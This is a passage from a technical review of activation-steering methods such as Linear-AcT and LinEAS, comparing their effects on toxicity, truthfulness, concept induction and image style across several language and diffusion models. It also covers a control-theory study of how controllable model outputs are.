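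Both AcT methods did best at λ = 1, as the theory predicts, when applied to the normalisation layers in Gemma and the attention layers in Llama. They still required choosing which layers to steer. In Llama's MLP layers, for example, Linear-AcT's best λ was 0.8 and the MMLU score fell by 3.4 points.

These results give no reason to prefer Linear-AcT to Mean-AcT. On Gemma, Linear-AcT also raised Wikipedia perplexity more, by 0.81 compared with 0.23 for Mean-AcT. With Llama3-8B-instruct as a second judge of toxicity, Linear-AcT's reductions were smaller, at 3.2× on Gemma and 2.2× on Llama. Mean-AcT did better on Llama under this judge, with 5.6% of outputs rated toxic against 6.7% for Linear-AcT. Linear-AcT did preserve more variety, with an overlap score between generated texts of 0.134, against 0.140 for Mean-AcT and 0.130 without steering.

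An outside group, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), repeated the test at λ = 1 in *Steering by Influence*, using Gemma-2-2B and a smaller Llama model, Llama-3.2-3B. Linear-AcT cut toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts from 3.3% to 0.5% on Gemma, close to the original result, but only from 3.6% to 1.9% on Llama. MMLU fell by 2.6 points on Gemma and 4.5 on Llama. The group probably steered Llama's MLP layers, where Rodríguez and colleagues also got weaker results, so the choice of layers may explain much of the difference.

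### Adding a concept

An experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues provides better evidence for rescaling. They made Gemma2-2B write about one of seven concepts, including football, clouds and flowers. For each concept, the target was 700 sentences that contained it and the source was 700 sentences about other concepts. The model then wrote 500 sentences at each strength, and Llama3-8B-instruct judged whether they referred to the concept.

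With Linear-AcT, the concept was most frequent near λ = 1, where it appeared in a median of 87% of sentences, and the text deteriorated at higher strengths. Mean-AcT peaked near λ = 2.5, although λ = 1 should mean full transport. Given the opening "Once upon a time", the unsteered model wrote about an old man collecting mushrooms. With Linear-AcT for football, at λ = 0.5 it wrote about a woman who played soccer on Saturdays, and at λ = 1 it wrote about the history of football.

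ITI-C reached a similar frequency and perplexity at a strength of about 5. Linear-AcT's advantage is therefore that users know what strength to use, not that it has a larger effect.

Full transport (λ = 1) has a clear definition, but it isn't necessarily a safe default because it may weaken the model's other abilities. Rodríguez and colleagues tracked perplexity in this experiment, but not MMLU. When Dixon and colleagues induced the same seven concepts at λ = 1, the target concept appeared in 71% of Gemma's texts and MMLU fell from 54.9% to 46.6%. On Llama-3.2-3B, the concept appeared in only 25% of texts, and MMLU fell from 55.7% to 43.1%.

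### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common false answers. It has two multiple-choice metrics. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the correct answer the highest probability, and MC2 is the average share of probability it gives to true answers. The source activations came from questions paired with false answers, and the target activations from questions paired with true ones.

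| Method | MC1, Gemma2-2B | MC1, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 21.05% | 25.46% |
| AurA | 21.20% | 25.34% |
| ActAdd | 23.01% | 26.19% |
| ITI-C | 24.53% | 30.11% |
| Mean-AcT | 25.07% | 32.88% |
| Linear-AcT | 26.00% | 33.22% |

Linear-AcT raised MC1 by 4.95 percentage points on Gemma and 7.76 on Llama, and MC2 by 7.37 and 8.42 points. MMLU fell by 1.6 points on Gemma and 0.6 on Llama. Most of the gain came from the shift, since rescaling added only about 0.9 points of MC1 on Gemma and 0.3 on Llama. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Apple's web post about the paper, describes the gains as "a 4.9x and 7.5x increase", but the scores it lists show increases of about 1.2× and 1.3×. The quoted figures seem to be percentage points mislabeled as multiples.

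Dixon and colleagues also found an improvement in the outside test, measuring MC1 gains of 4.7 points on Gemma and 3.9 on Llama-3.2-3B with 1,024 pairs of examples. But they built the maps from one half of TruthfulQA and tested on the other, so the gains may partly reflect how true answers are worded in this benchmark. Even after steering, the models in both studies chose a false answer to at least two thirds of the questions.

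### Image styles and pink elephants

Diffusion models create an image from random noise by removing the noise in steps, guided by a text prompt. Rodríguez and colleagues applied Linear-AcT unchanged to two such models, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and FLUX.1 Schnell. They adapted ITI-C to images for comparison. They found that AurA produced noisy images, and they considered ActAdd inapplicable.

A user can prompt a model for a sketch but has little control over how sketchy the result is. To make the strength of a style adjustable, the researchers used 2,048 image captions as the source and the same captions with style tags as the target. For cyberpunk, the tags included "neon lights" and "rain-soaked streets". They tested six styles on 512 other captions. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, to assess whether the style was present and how closely the image still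 matched its original caption.

On SDXL, Linear-AcT at λ = 1 raised the share of images showing the style from about 12% to about 95%, while keeping about 80% of the similarity to the caption. The effect again peaked at λ = 1 on both models, while ITI-C worked best at λ = 2 on SDXL and λ = 1 on FLUX. Some of the published FLUX examples show only a weak sketch or watercolour effect.

The other experiment concerned negation. Image models often draw a pink elephant when the prompt asks for a picture without one. Apple suggests that the text encoder may treat a sentence as a bag of words and miss the "without". Rodríguez and colleagues learned maps from captions that mention a pink elephant, a gorilla or a white bear to the same captions without the animal. They then tested prompts with phrases such as "a gorilla cannot be seen anywhere". Linear-AcT removed the animals more effectively than ITI-C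 and preserved more of the image.

Linear-AcT also failed in some FLUX examples, leaving the white bear or the gorilla in place while ITI-C at a strength of 5 removed them. At full strength, both methods sometimes changed other parts of the picture. The practical benefit is also uncertain, because a user could delete the phrase about the elephant. The maps would be more useful for objects that a model adds when the prompt doesn't mention them, but the experiment did not cover this case.

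### Where separate straight lines fall short

Rodríguez and colleagues name three limits: the maps are linear, they treat neurons as independent, and they depend entirely on the sample sentences. The number of samples may matter less than how well they represent the concept. On TruthfulQA, Dixon and colleagues found that 32 pairs worked almost as well as 1,024 (an MC1 of 24.5% against 25.6% on Gemma).

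A straight line fits a distribution with a single peak reasonably well, and the researchers report that most activations have such a distribution. A line fails when a concept has several forms that need different corrections, because it can only average those corrections.

Linear-AcT adjusts each neuron independently, which can limit it even if every neuron's activations follow a bell curve. For example, two neurons might rise together on toxic sentences, while on other sentences one rises as the other falls. Each neuron alone could have the same distribution in both sets, so Linear-AcT would change nothing, even though the two neurons together clearly separate toxic sentences from the others.

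These simplifications may be more harmful in newer image models. In *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tried to stop two such models, Z-Image and Infinity, from producing unsafe images. Their method, CAT, trains a small neural network to move unsafe activations and leave safe ones alone. The table shows the best setting they found for each method. The CLIP score measures how well images match harmless prompts.

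| Method | Unsafe images, Z-Image | CLIP score | Unsafe images, Infinity | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33.9% | 0.35 | 31.7% | 0.33 |
| Mean shift | 9.6% | 0.34 | 12.2% | 0.32 |
| Linear-AcT | 2.6% | 0.22 | 2.6% | 0.16 |
| CAT | 7.0% | 0.33 | 4.8% | 0.32 |

Linear-AcT left the fewest unsafe images, but Chrabąszcz and colleagues attribute this largely to image damage. With no limit on when it acted, it produced no unsafe images on Infinity, but its CLIP score was 0.07 and they describe the output as essentially noise. Their version differed slightly from the original because it calculated one shift from the average over all image positions and applied it at every position. Still, the plain mean shift worked under the same conditions and did far less damage, so the rescaling that sets Linear-AcT apart appears to have made the results worse in this test.

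## LinEAS and later tests of how far models can be steered

Linear-AcT fits the map for each layer separately, so it cannot adjust an early map to suit later layers. LinEAS (linear end-to-end activation steering) removes this limit by training all the maps together. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

### Errors that grow between layers

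A straight line rarely matches two distributions exactly, so each map leaves a small error. If the first map leaves a neuron's activation 0.1 too high and a neuron in the next layer multiplies that activation by 10, the error there is 1. Linear-AcT then fits the second layer's map to the shifted activations, which corrects as much of the error as a straight line can, but it can no longer change the first map. Rodríguez and colleagues suspect that the leftover errors make layer-by-layer maps work less well on new text.

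LinEAS keeps the model's weights frozen and inserts a map after each chosen layer. The maps have the same form as in Linear-AcT, ωa + β, with one ω and one β per neuron. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Run the source sentences through the model with all the current maps in place.
2. For each neuron, sort the steered source activations and the target activations, which come from the unmodified model.
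3. Add up the squared differences between the sorted lists over all neurons and layers.
4. Adjust every ω and β slightly to reduce that total.

With n sentences in each set, the total is

loss = Σ over layers Σ over neurons (1/n) · Σ (u(i) − v(i))²,

where u(i) is the i-th smallest steered activation and v(i) the i-th smallest target activation. For one neuron, this quantity is the squared Wasserstein distance, the least average squared movement that turns one list into the other. In the earlier example, the mean shift produced 4, 5 and 6 where the target had 3, 5 and 7, so that neuron would add (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67, to the loss.

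The error of 1 in the second layer now also counts against the first map. Joint training may also help with the pairs of neurons that Linear-AcT misses, which differ between toxic and other sentences only in how their activations vary together. A later neuron that adds up such a pair will have a different spread in the two sets of sentences, and this difference enters the loss. LinEAS still compares only one neuron at a time. LinEAS co-author Maiorca (2026) explains in a doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, that a few dozen sentences are too few to compare thousands of neurons jointly, and that a loss designed to do so worked less well.

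### A penalty that selects neurons

A neuron with ω = 1 and β = 0 keeps its original activation. LinEAS can therefore limit how many neurons it changes by adding a penalty to the loss:

γ · Σ over layers [ Σ over neurons (|ω − 1| + |β|) + √d · (‖ω − 1‖ + ‖β‖) ].

Here d is the number of neurons in the layer, and ‖ω − 1‖ is the length of the vector of the layer's ω − 1 values. The sum over neurons favours leaving individual neurons unchanged, and the lengths favour leaving whole layers unchanged. After each training step, the algorithm moves each ω towards 1 and each β towards 0, without going past those values. If the move is 0.01, an ω of 1.004 becomes exactly 1, while an ω of 1.3 becomes 1.29. A larger γ leaves fewer neurons changed.

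Linear-AcT cannot make this choice across layers because it fits their maps one at a time. It is faster to fit, since a formula gives ω and β directly, while LinEAS sends gradients back through the whole model at every step. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodriguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025), an earlier draft of the LinEAS paper, reports 16 seconds for Linear-AcT and 564 seconds for 1,000 steps of LinEAS, using 32 sentences from each set. Once trained, the two kinds of map require the same computation when run on the same layers. For images, Rodriguez, Klein and colleagues note in the released LinEAS code that 50 steps at a higher learning rate are usually enough.

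### Toxicity with 32 examples

The main experiment used only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw. As in the Linear-AcT experiment, the researchers scored the steered models with a classifier and 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). They also added Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a set of 2,546 prompts.

For one baseline, the researchers fine-tuned a small set of added weights by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when this same classifier judged its text non-toxic. This gave the baseline an unusual advantage because it was trained directly for the test score, while LinEAS never used the classifier. Another baseline, ReFT, learns changes to a model's activations from paired examples, which do not exist for this task. For prompting, the researchers put "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:" before each opening.

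The draft covers four models. Each cell shows the percentage of toxic continuations on RTP, then on TET:

| Method | Qwen-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.00 / 23.09 | 4.00 / 13.39 | 4.30 / 18.62 | 3.92 / 25.16 |
| Prompting | 4.07 / 21.02 | 4.60 / 12.32 | 4.20 / 15.69 | 6.80 / 21.22 |
| CAA, all layers | 1.15 / 5.77 | 0.80 / 2.44 | 0.07 / 0.33 | 1.20 / 9.25 |
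| ReFT | 2.57 / 18.17 | 2.85 / 11.15 | 2.25 / 10.39 | 3.33 / 20.38 |
| ITI-C | 1.87 / 18.16 | 1.17 / 7.15 | 2.83 / 15.18 | 2.97 / 20.68 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.50 / 13.88 | 1.60 / 7.76 | 2.23 / 11.08 | 2.25 / 16.04 |
| LinEAS | 1.07 / 12.70 | 0.73 / 4.02 | 2.30 / 12.09 | 1.88 / 15.39 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.07 / 7.94 | 0.83 / 3.47 | 1.97 / 5.07 | 1.30 / 6.59 |

The next table shows what each method did to the models' other abilities, with Wikipedia perplexity first and the MMLU score second:

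| Method | Qwen-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 13.67 / 60.95 | 14.79 / 53.03 | 8.49 / 48.31 | 10.67 / 74.26 |
| Prompting | 13.65 / 60.96 | 14.81 / 53.18 | 8.51 / 48.23 | 10.65 / 74.23 |
| CAA, all layers | 19.30 / 37.67 | 23.52 / 26.86 | >1,000 / 23.14 | 12.83 / 48.58 |
| ReFT | 15.58 / 58.84 | 19.93 / 48.99 | 51.58 / 35.56 | 13.80 / 70.43 |
| ITI-C | 12.39 / 60.88 | 14.00 / 52.78 | 7.71 / 48.47 | 9.56 / 74.20 |
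| Linear-AcT | 13.88 / 60.09 | 14.78 / 52.43 | 8.67 / 47.71 | 10.77 / 73.56 |
| LinEAS | 14.10 / 59.97 | 15.46 / 52.22 | 8.38 / 48.13 | 10.83 / 73.56 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.70 / 60.78 | 15.38 / 52.56 | 8.67 / 47.76 | 10.68 / 74.08 |

CAA has the lowest toxicity in most columns only because it damaged the models so badly that they produced gibberish, which is rarely toxic. Applying CAA to the middle layer alone did little damage but hardly reduced toxicity. LinEAS also did little damage, raising perplexity by at most 0.67 and lowering MMLU by less than one point.

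Joint training helped most on Gemma2-2B, where LinEAS left about half as much toxicity as Linear-AcT on both benchmarks. On the two Qwen models, its lead was small and mostly within the variation between runs, and on DeepSeek-7B Linear-AcT did slightly better. In its own paper, Linear-AcT used more example sentences and reduced Gemma2-2B's toxicity on RTP to 0.56%, so joint training may matter most when examples are scarce. Maiorca adds that LinEAS depends less than Linear-AcT on which layers the researcher chooses.

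The draft describes LinEAS as often on par with reinforcement learning. That holds on RTP for the two smaller models, but on TET, reinforcement learning left less than half as much toxicity as LinEAS in DeepSeek-7B and Qwen-7B. The published abstract says only that LinEAS is "becoming competitive" with methods that can use the classifier. According to Maiorca, the published version covers three language models instead of four and reports a stronger classifier-trained baseline, LoFIT-RL. It keeps the draft's headline figure, a 5.5× reduction in toxicity on Gemma2-2B, which is correct for RTP (4.00% to 0.73%), but the reduction on TET was 3.3×.

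Reinforcement learning also kept perplexity and MMLU close to their original values, so this experiment gives no evidence that fine-tuning harms a model more than steering does. LinEAS's clearer advantages are that it trained about ten times faster (564 seconds versus 5,940) and needed no classifier. The prompting result is harder to generalise because it comes from a single instruction.

### Fewer neurons, two concepts and image styles

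Rodríguez and colleagues raised γ on Qwen-7B until LinEAS changed only about 1% of the available neurons. Toxicity stayed about as low as when LinEAS changed all of them, and perplexity and MMLU improved slightly. Training for 100 steps had little effect on toxicity, while training for 10,000 steps gradually damaged the model.

The draft also tests whether two maps can be combined. The researchers trained separate maps for day, night, elephant, football and fishing on Gemma2-2B, then applied two in succession while the model continued "Once upon a time". They used a larger model to judge which concepts appeared.

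| Method | Concept appears with its own map | Both concepts appear with two maps |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-AcT | 82% | 1.3% |
| LinEAS, no penalty | 73% | 16% |
| LinEAS, with penalty | Slightly lower | 19% |

Linear-AcT was better than LinEAS at inducing a single concept, but its maps almost never worked when combined. Even with LinEAS, only one in five texts contained both concepts. Asking the model to include both worked nearly as often, 17% of the time, and required no training.

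For images, the team used DMD2, a model that produces a picture in a single step, and trained maps for five styles with 32 source and 32 target prompts each. The CLIP score for style was only slightly higher with LinEAS (0.30) than with Linear-AcT (0.29). LinEAS had a clearer lead in a human study, in which ten participants compared steered images for 100 combinations of prompt and style and chose the one that best blended the two while staying faithful to the original. They chose LinEAS 63% of the time and Linear-AcT or ITI-C the rest. The participants judged style and faithfulness in one question, so the study doesn't show whether LinEAS did better on style, faithfulness or both.

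### Steering only when necessary

LinEAS applies its maps to every input, including harmless text. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate that sets the steering strength for each token. In each layer, a simple classifier trained on undesired and neutral examples estimates the probability h that a token belongs with the undesired ones. The gate uses h to mix the original and steered activations, as Linear-AcT does with λ, so a token with h = 0.1 moves only a tenth of the way to its steered activation. The gate works with any steering method, but it requires a third set of example sentences, which again can be as small as 32.

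The researchers compared methods at the strength that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity by no more than 5% and lowering MMLU by no more than 3%. The table shows toxicity on TET without the gate and then with it:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.50% | 18.53% | 29.39% |
| CAA | 13.67% → 8.64% | 4.51% → 3.48% | 14.19% → 9.79% |
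| ITI | 16.50% → 11.79% | 6.97% → 3.17% | 18.76% → 13.84% |
| LinEAS | 9.78% → 3.98% | 6.50% → 2.26% | 15.57% → 12.80% |

The gate helped in all nine cases. Without it, and with its strength chosen under the same limits, CAA left less toxicity than LinEAS on two of the three models, a better showing for CAA than in the LinEAS paper. This result isn't decisive, because Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained LinEAS for only 150 steps and applied it to the attention outputs rather than the normalisation layers that had worked best before. But a plain shift was also hard to beat in the Linear-AcT experiments, and much of CAA's apparent weakness in the LinEAS paper came from using it at full strength in every layer.

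In a second experiment, the researchers steered a model from sentences about bananas towards refusals. Without the gate, CAA and ITI also disrupted a fairy tale about an old man in a forest, which the model continued with text about programming, but with the gate it continued the story normally. The gated text about bananas was less successful. It avoided the fruit, but one continuation had a monkey living in a text file. In image models, the gate usually detected whether a picture contained the concept but not where it was, so a blur meant only for a banana often spread across the picture.

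### Giving some examples more weight

With only 32 examples, a few poor ones can distort a map. Dixon and colleagues, whose tests of Linear-AcT appear above, address this by giving more weight to the target sentences that best express the concept. They measure this with influence functions, which estimate how a model's predictions would change if an example had counted for more in training. For the concept "giraffe", a sentence has high influence if training on it would make the model more likely to complete a suitable opening with a giraffe rather than something else.

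The weights change how the method matches sorted activations. With four equally weighted target sentences, each sentence's activation covers a quarter of the percentile range. If one sentence has a weight of 0.4, its activation covers 40% of the range and is matched with more of the source values. The weights can differ between layers, and the method works with both Linear-AcT and LinEAS. Dixon and colleagues report better steering than the unweighted versions on toxicity, concept induction and truthfulness, with the models' other abilities largely preserved. The weighting requires an extra gradient calculation for every example, which removes some of the simplicity that made Linear-AcT attractive.

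Dixon and colleagues also criticise the expert-unit approach that Suau's work began with. They consider steering through individual neurons unstable because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. This objection applies most strongly to self-conditioning and AurA, since Linear-AcT and LinEAS use all the neurons in a layer.

### Are the models controllable at all?

All these methods assume that some setting will produce the desired output. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, with Suau as last author, test that assumption using control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs govern a system's behaviour. They distinguish three properties, which a shower can illustrate:

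- **Reachability:** starting from cold pipes, some position of the tap gives water at 38°C.
- **Controllability:** some position gives 38°C whatever state the pipes were in at the start.
- **Calibration:** the water is at 38°C when the tap points to 38.

A shower is controllable but badly calibrated if every temperature is available and the markings are wrong. For a language model, the starting state is the opening of a conversation, the user's request corresponds to the tap, and a program that measures the output, such as a formality classifier, corresponds to the thermometer.

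Nobody can try every possible request, so Cheng and colleagues sample them at random. They divide the possible measurements into N bins, such as ten ranges of formality, and ignore any bin that the model hits with a probability below p. If a bin has probability p, then m independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^m. Making the chance of missing any of the N bins at most δ gives the required number of samples:

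m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) ).

For ten bins, with p and δ both at 0.05, 104 samples are enough. The result holds for any model because it doesn't depend on the model's internals. A second bound gives the number of starting states to sample. The researchers count a bin as controllable if at least a chosen share of starting states can reach it, and they set that share at 90% in the formality experiment.

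The guarantee applies only to the chosen measuring program and the chosen distribution of requests and starting states. If no sample lands in a bin, the model probably reaches that bin rarely with requests of that kind, but a differently worded request might still reach it.

### Formality, counting and position

In the main language experiment, the researchers asked three small models for stories with a formality between 0 and 1. The models had up to five turns, and after each attempt they were told whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without example stories, none of the models became fully controllable. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Feedback often made the models overshoot, even though it included both the requested and the measured formality.

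Qwen3-4B was the best calibrated, with a median error of 0.09 when given examples. Larger Qwen models were more controllable, but without examples even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing formalities at random.

In the image experiment, the researchers asked models for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, using 80 kinds of object. The best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects, though some of the error may come from the object detector used for counting. The correlation between requested and detected counts was above 0.9, so asking for more objects usually produced more. The image models were worse at placing an object in a requested position than at counting, and the researchers found that colour saturation was not controllable. By contrast, Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated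 when asked for an even or odd number or for a string of a given length.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that control is fragile and has to be checked for each task. Their evidence is strong for these models and requests, but the language models were small, and controllability improved with size, so the results don't establish how often current frontier models fail on similar tasks.

These experiments establish even less about activation steering, because they varied the prompt rather than the steering strength λ, which the framework also allows as an input. A model that doesn't write informally when prompted to might still do so when steered with a map trained on informal sentences, or it might fail in both cases.

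The three definitions help identify what the steering experiments have not measured. LinEAS still produced toxic continuations for 12% of the TET prompts on DeepSeek-7B. It is unclear from that average whether some prompts lead to toxic continuations at every strength, which would be a failure of controllability, or whether a different λ would have worked for each of them. Linear-AcT's scale from 0 to 1 is calibrated for activations, but not necessarily for outputs. Researchers could test both controllability and the calibration of outputs by sampling values of λ in place of requests and measuring the outputs from many different openings.
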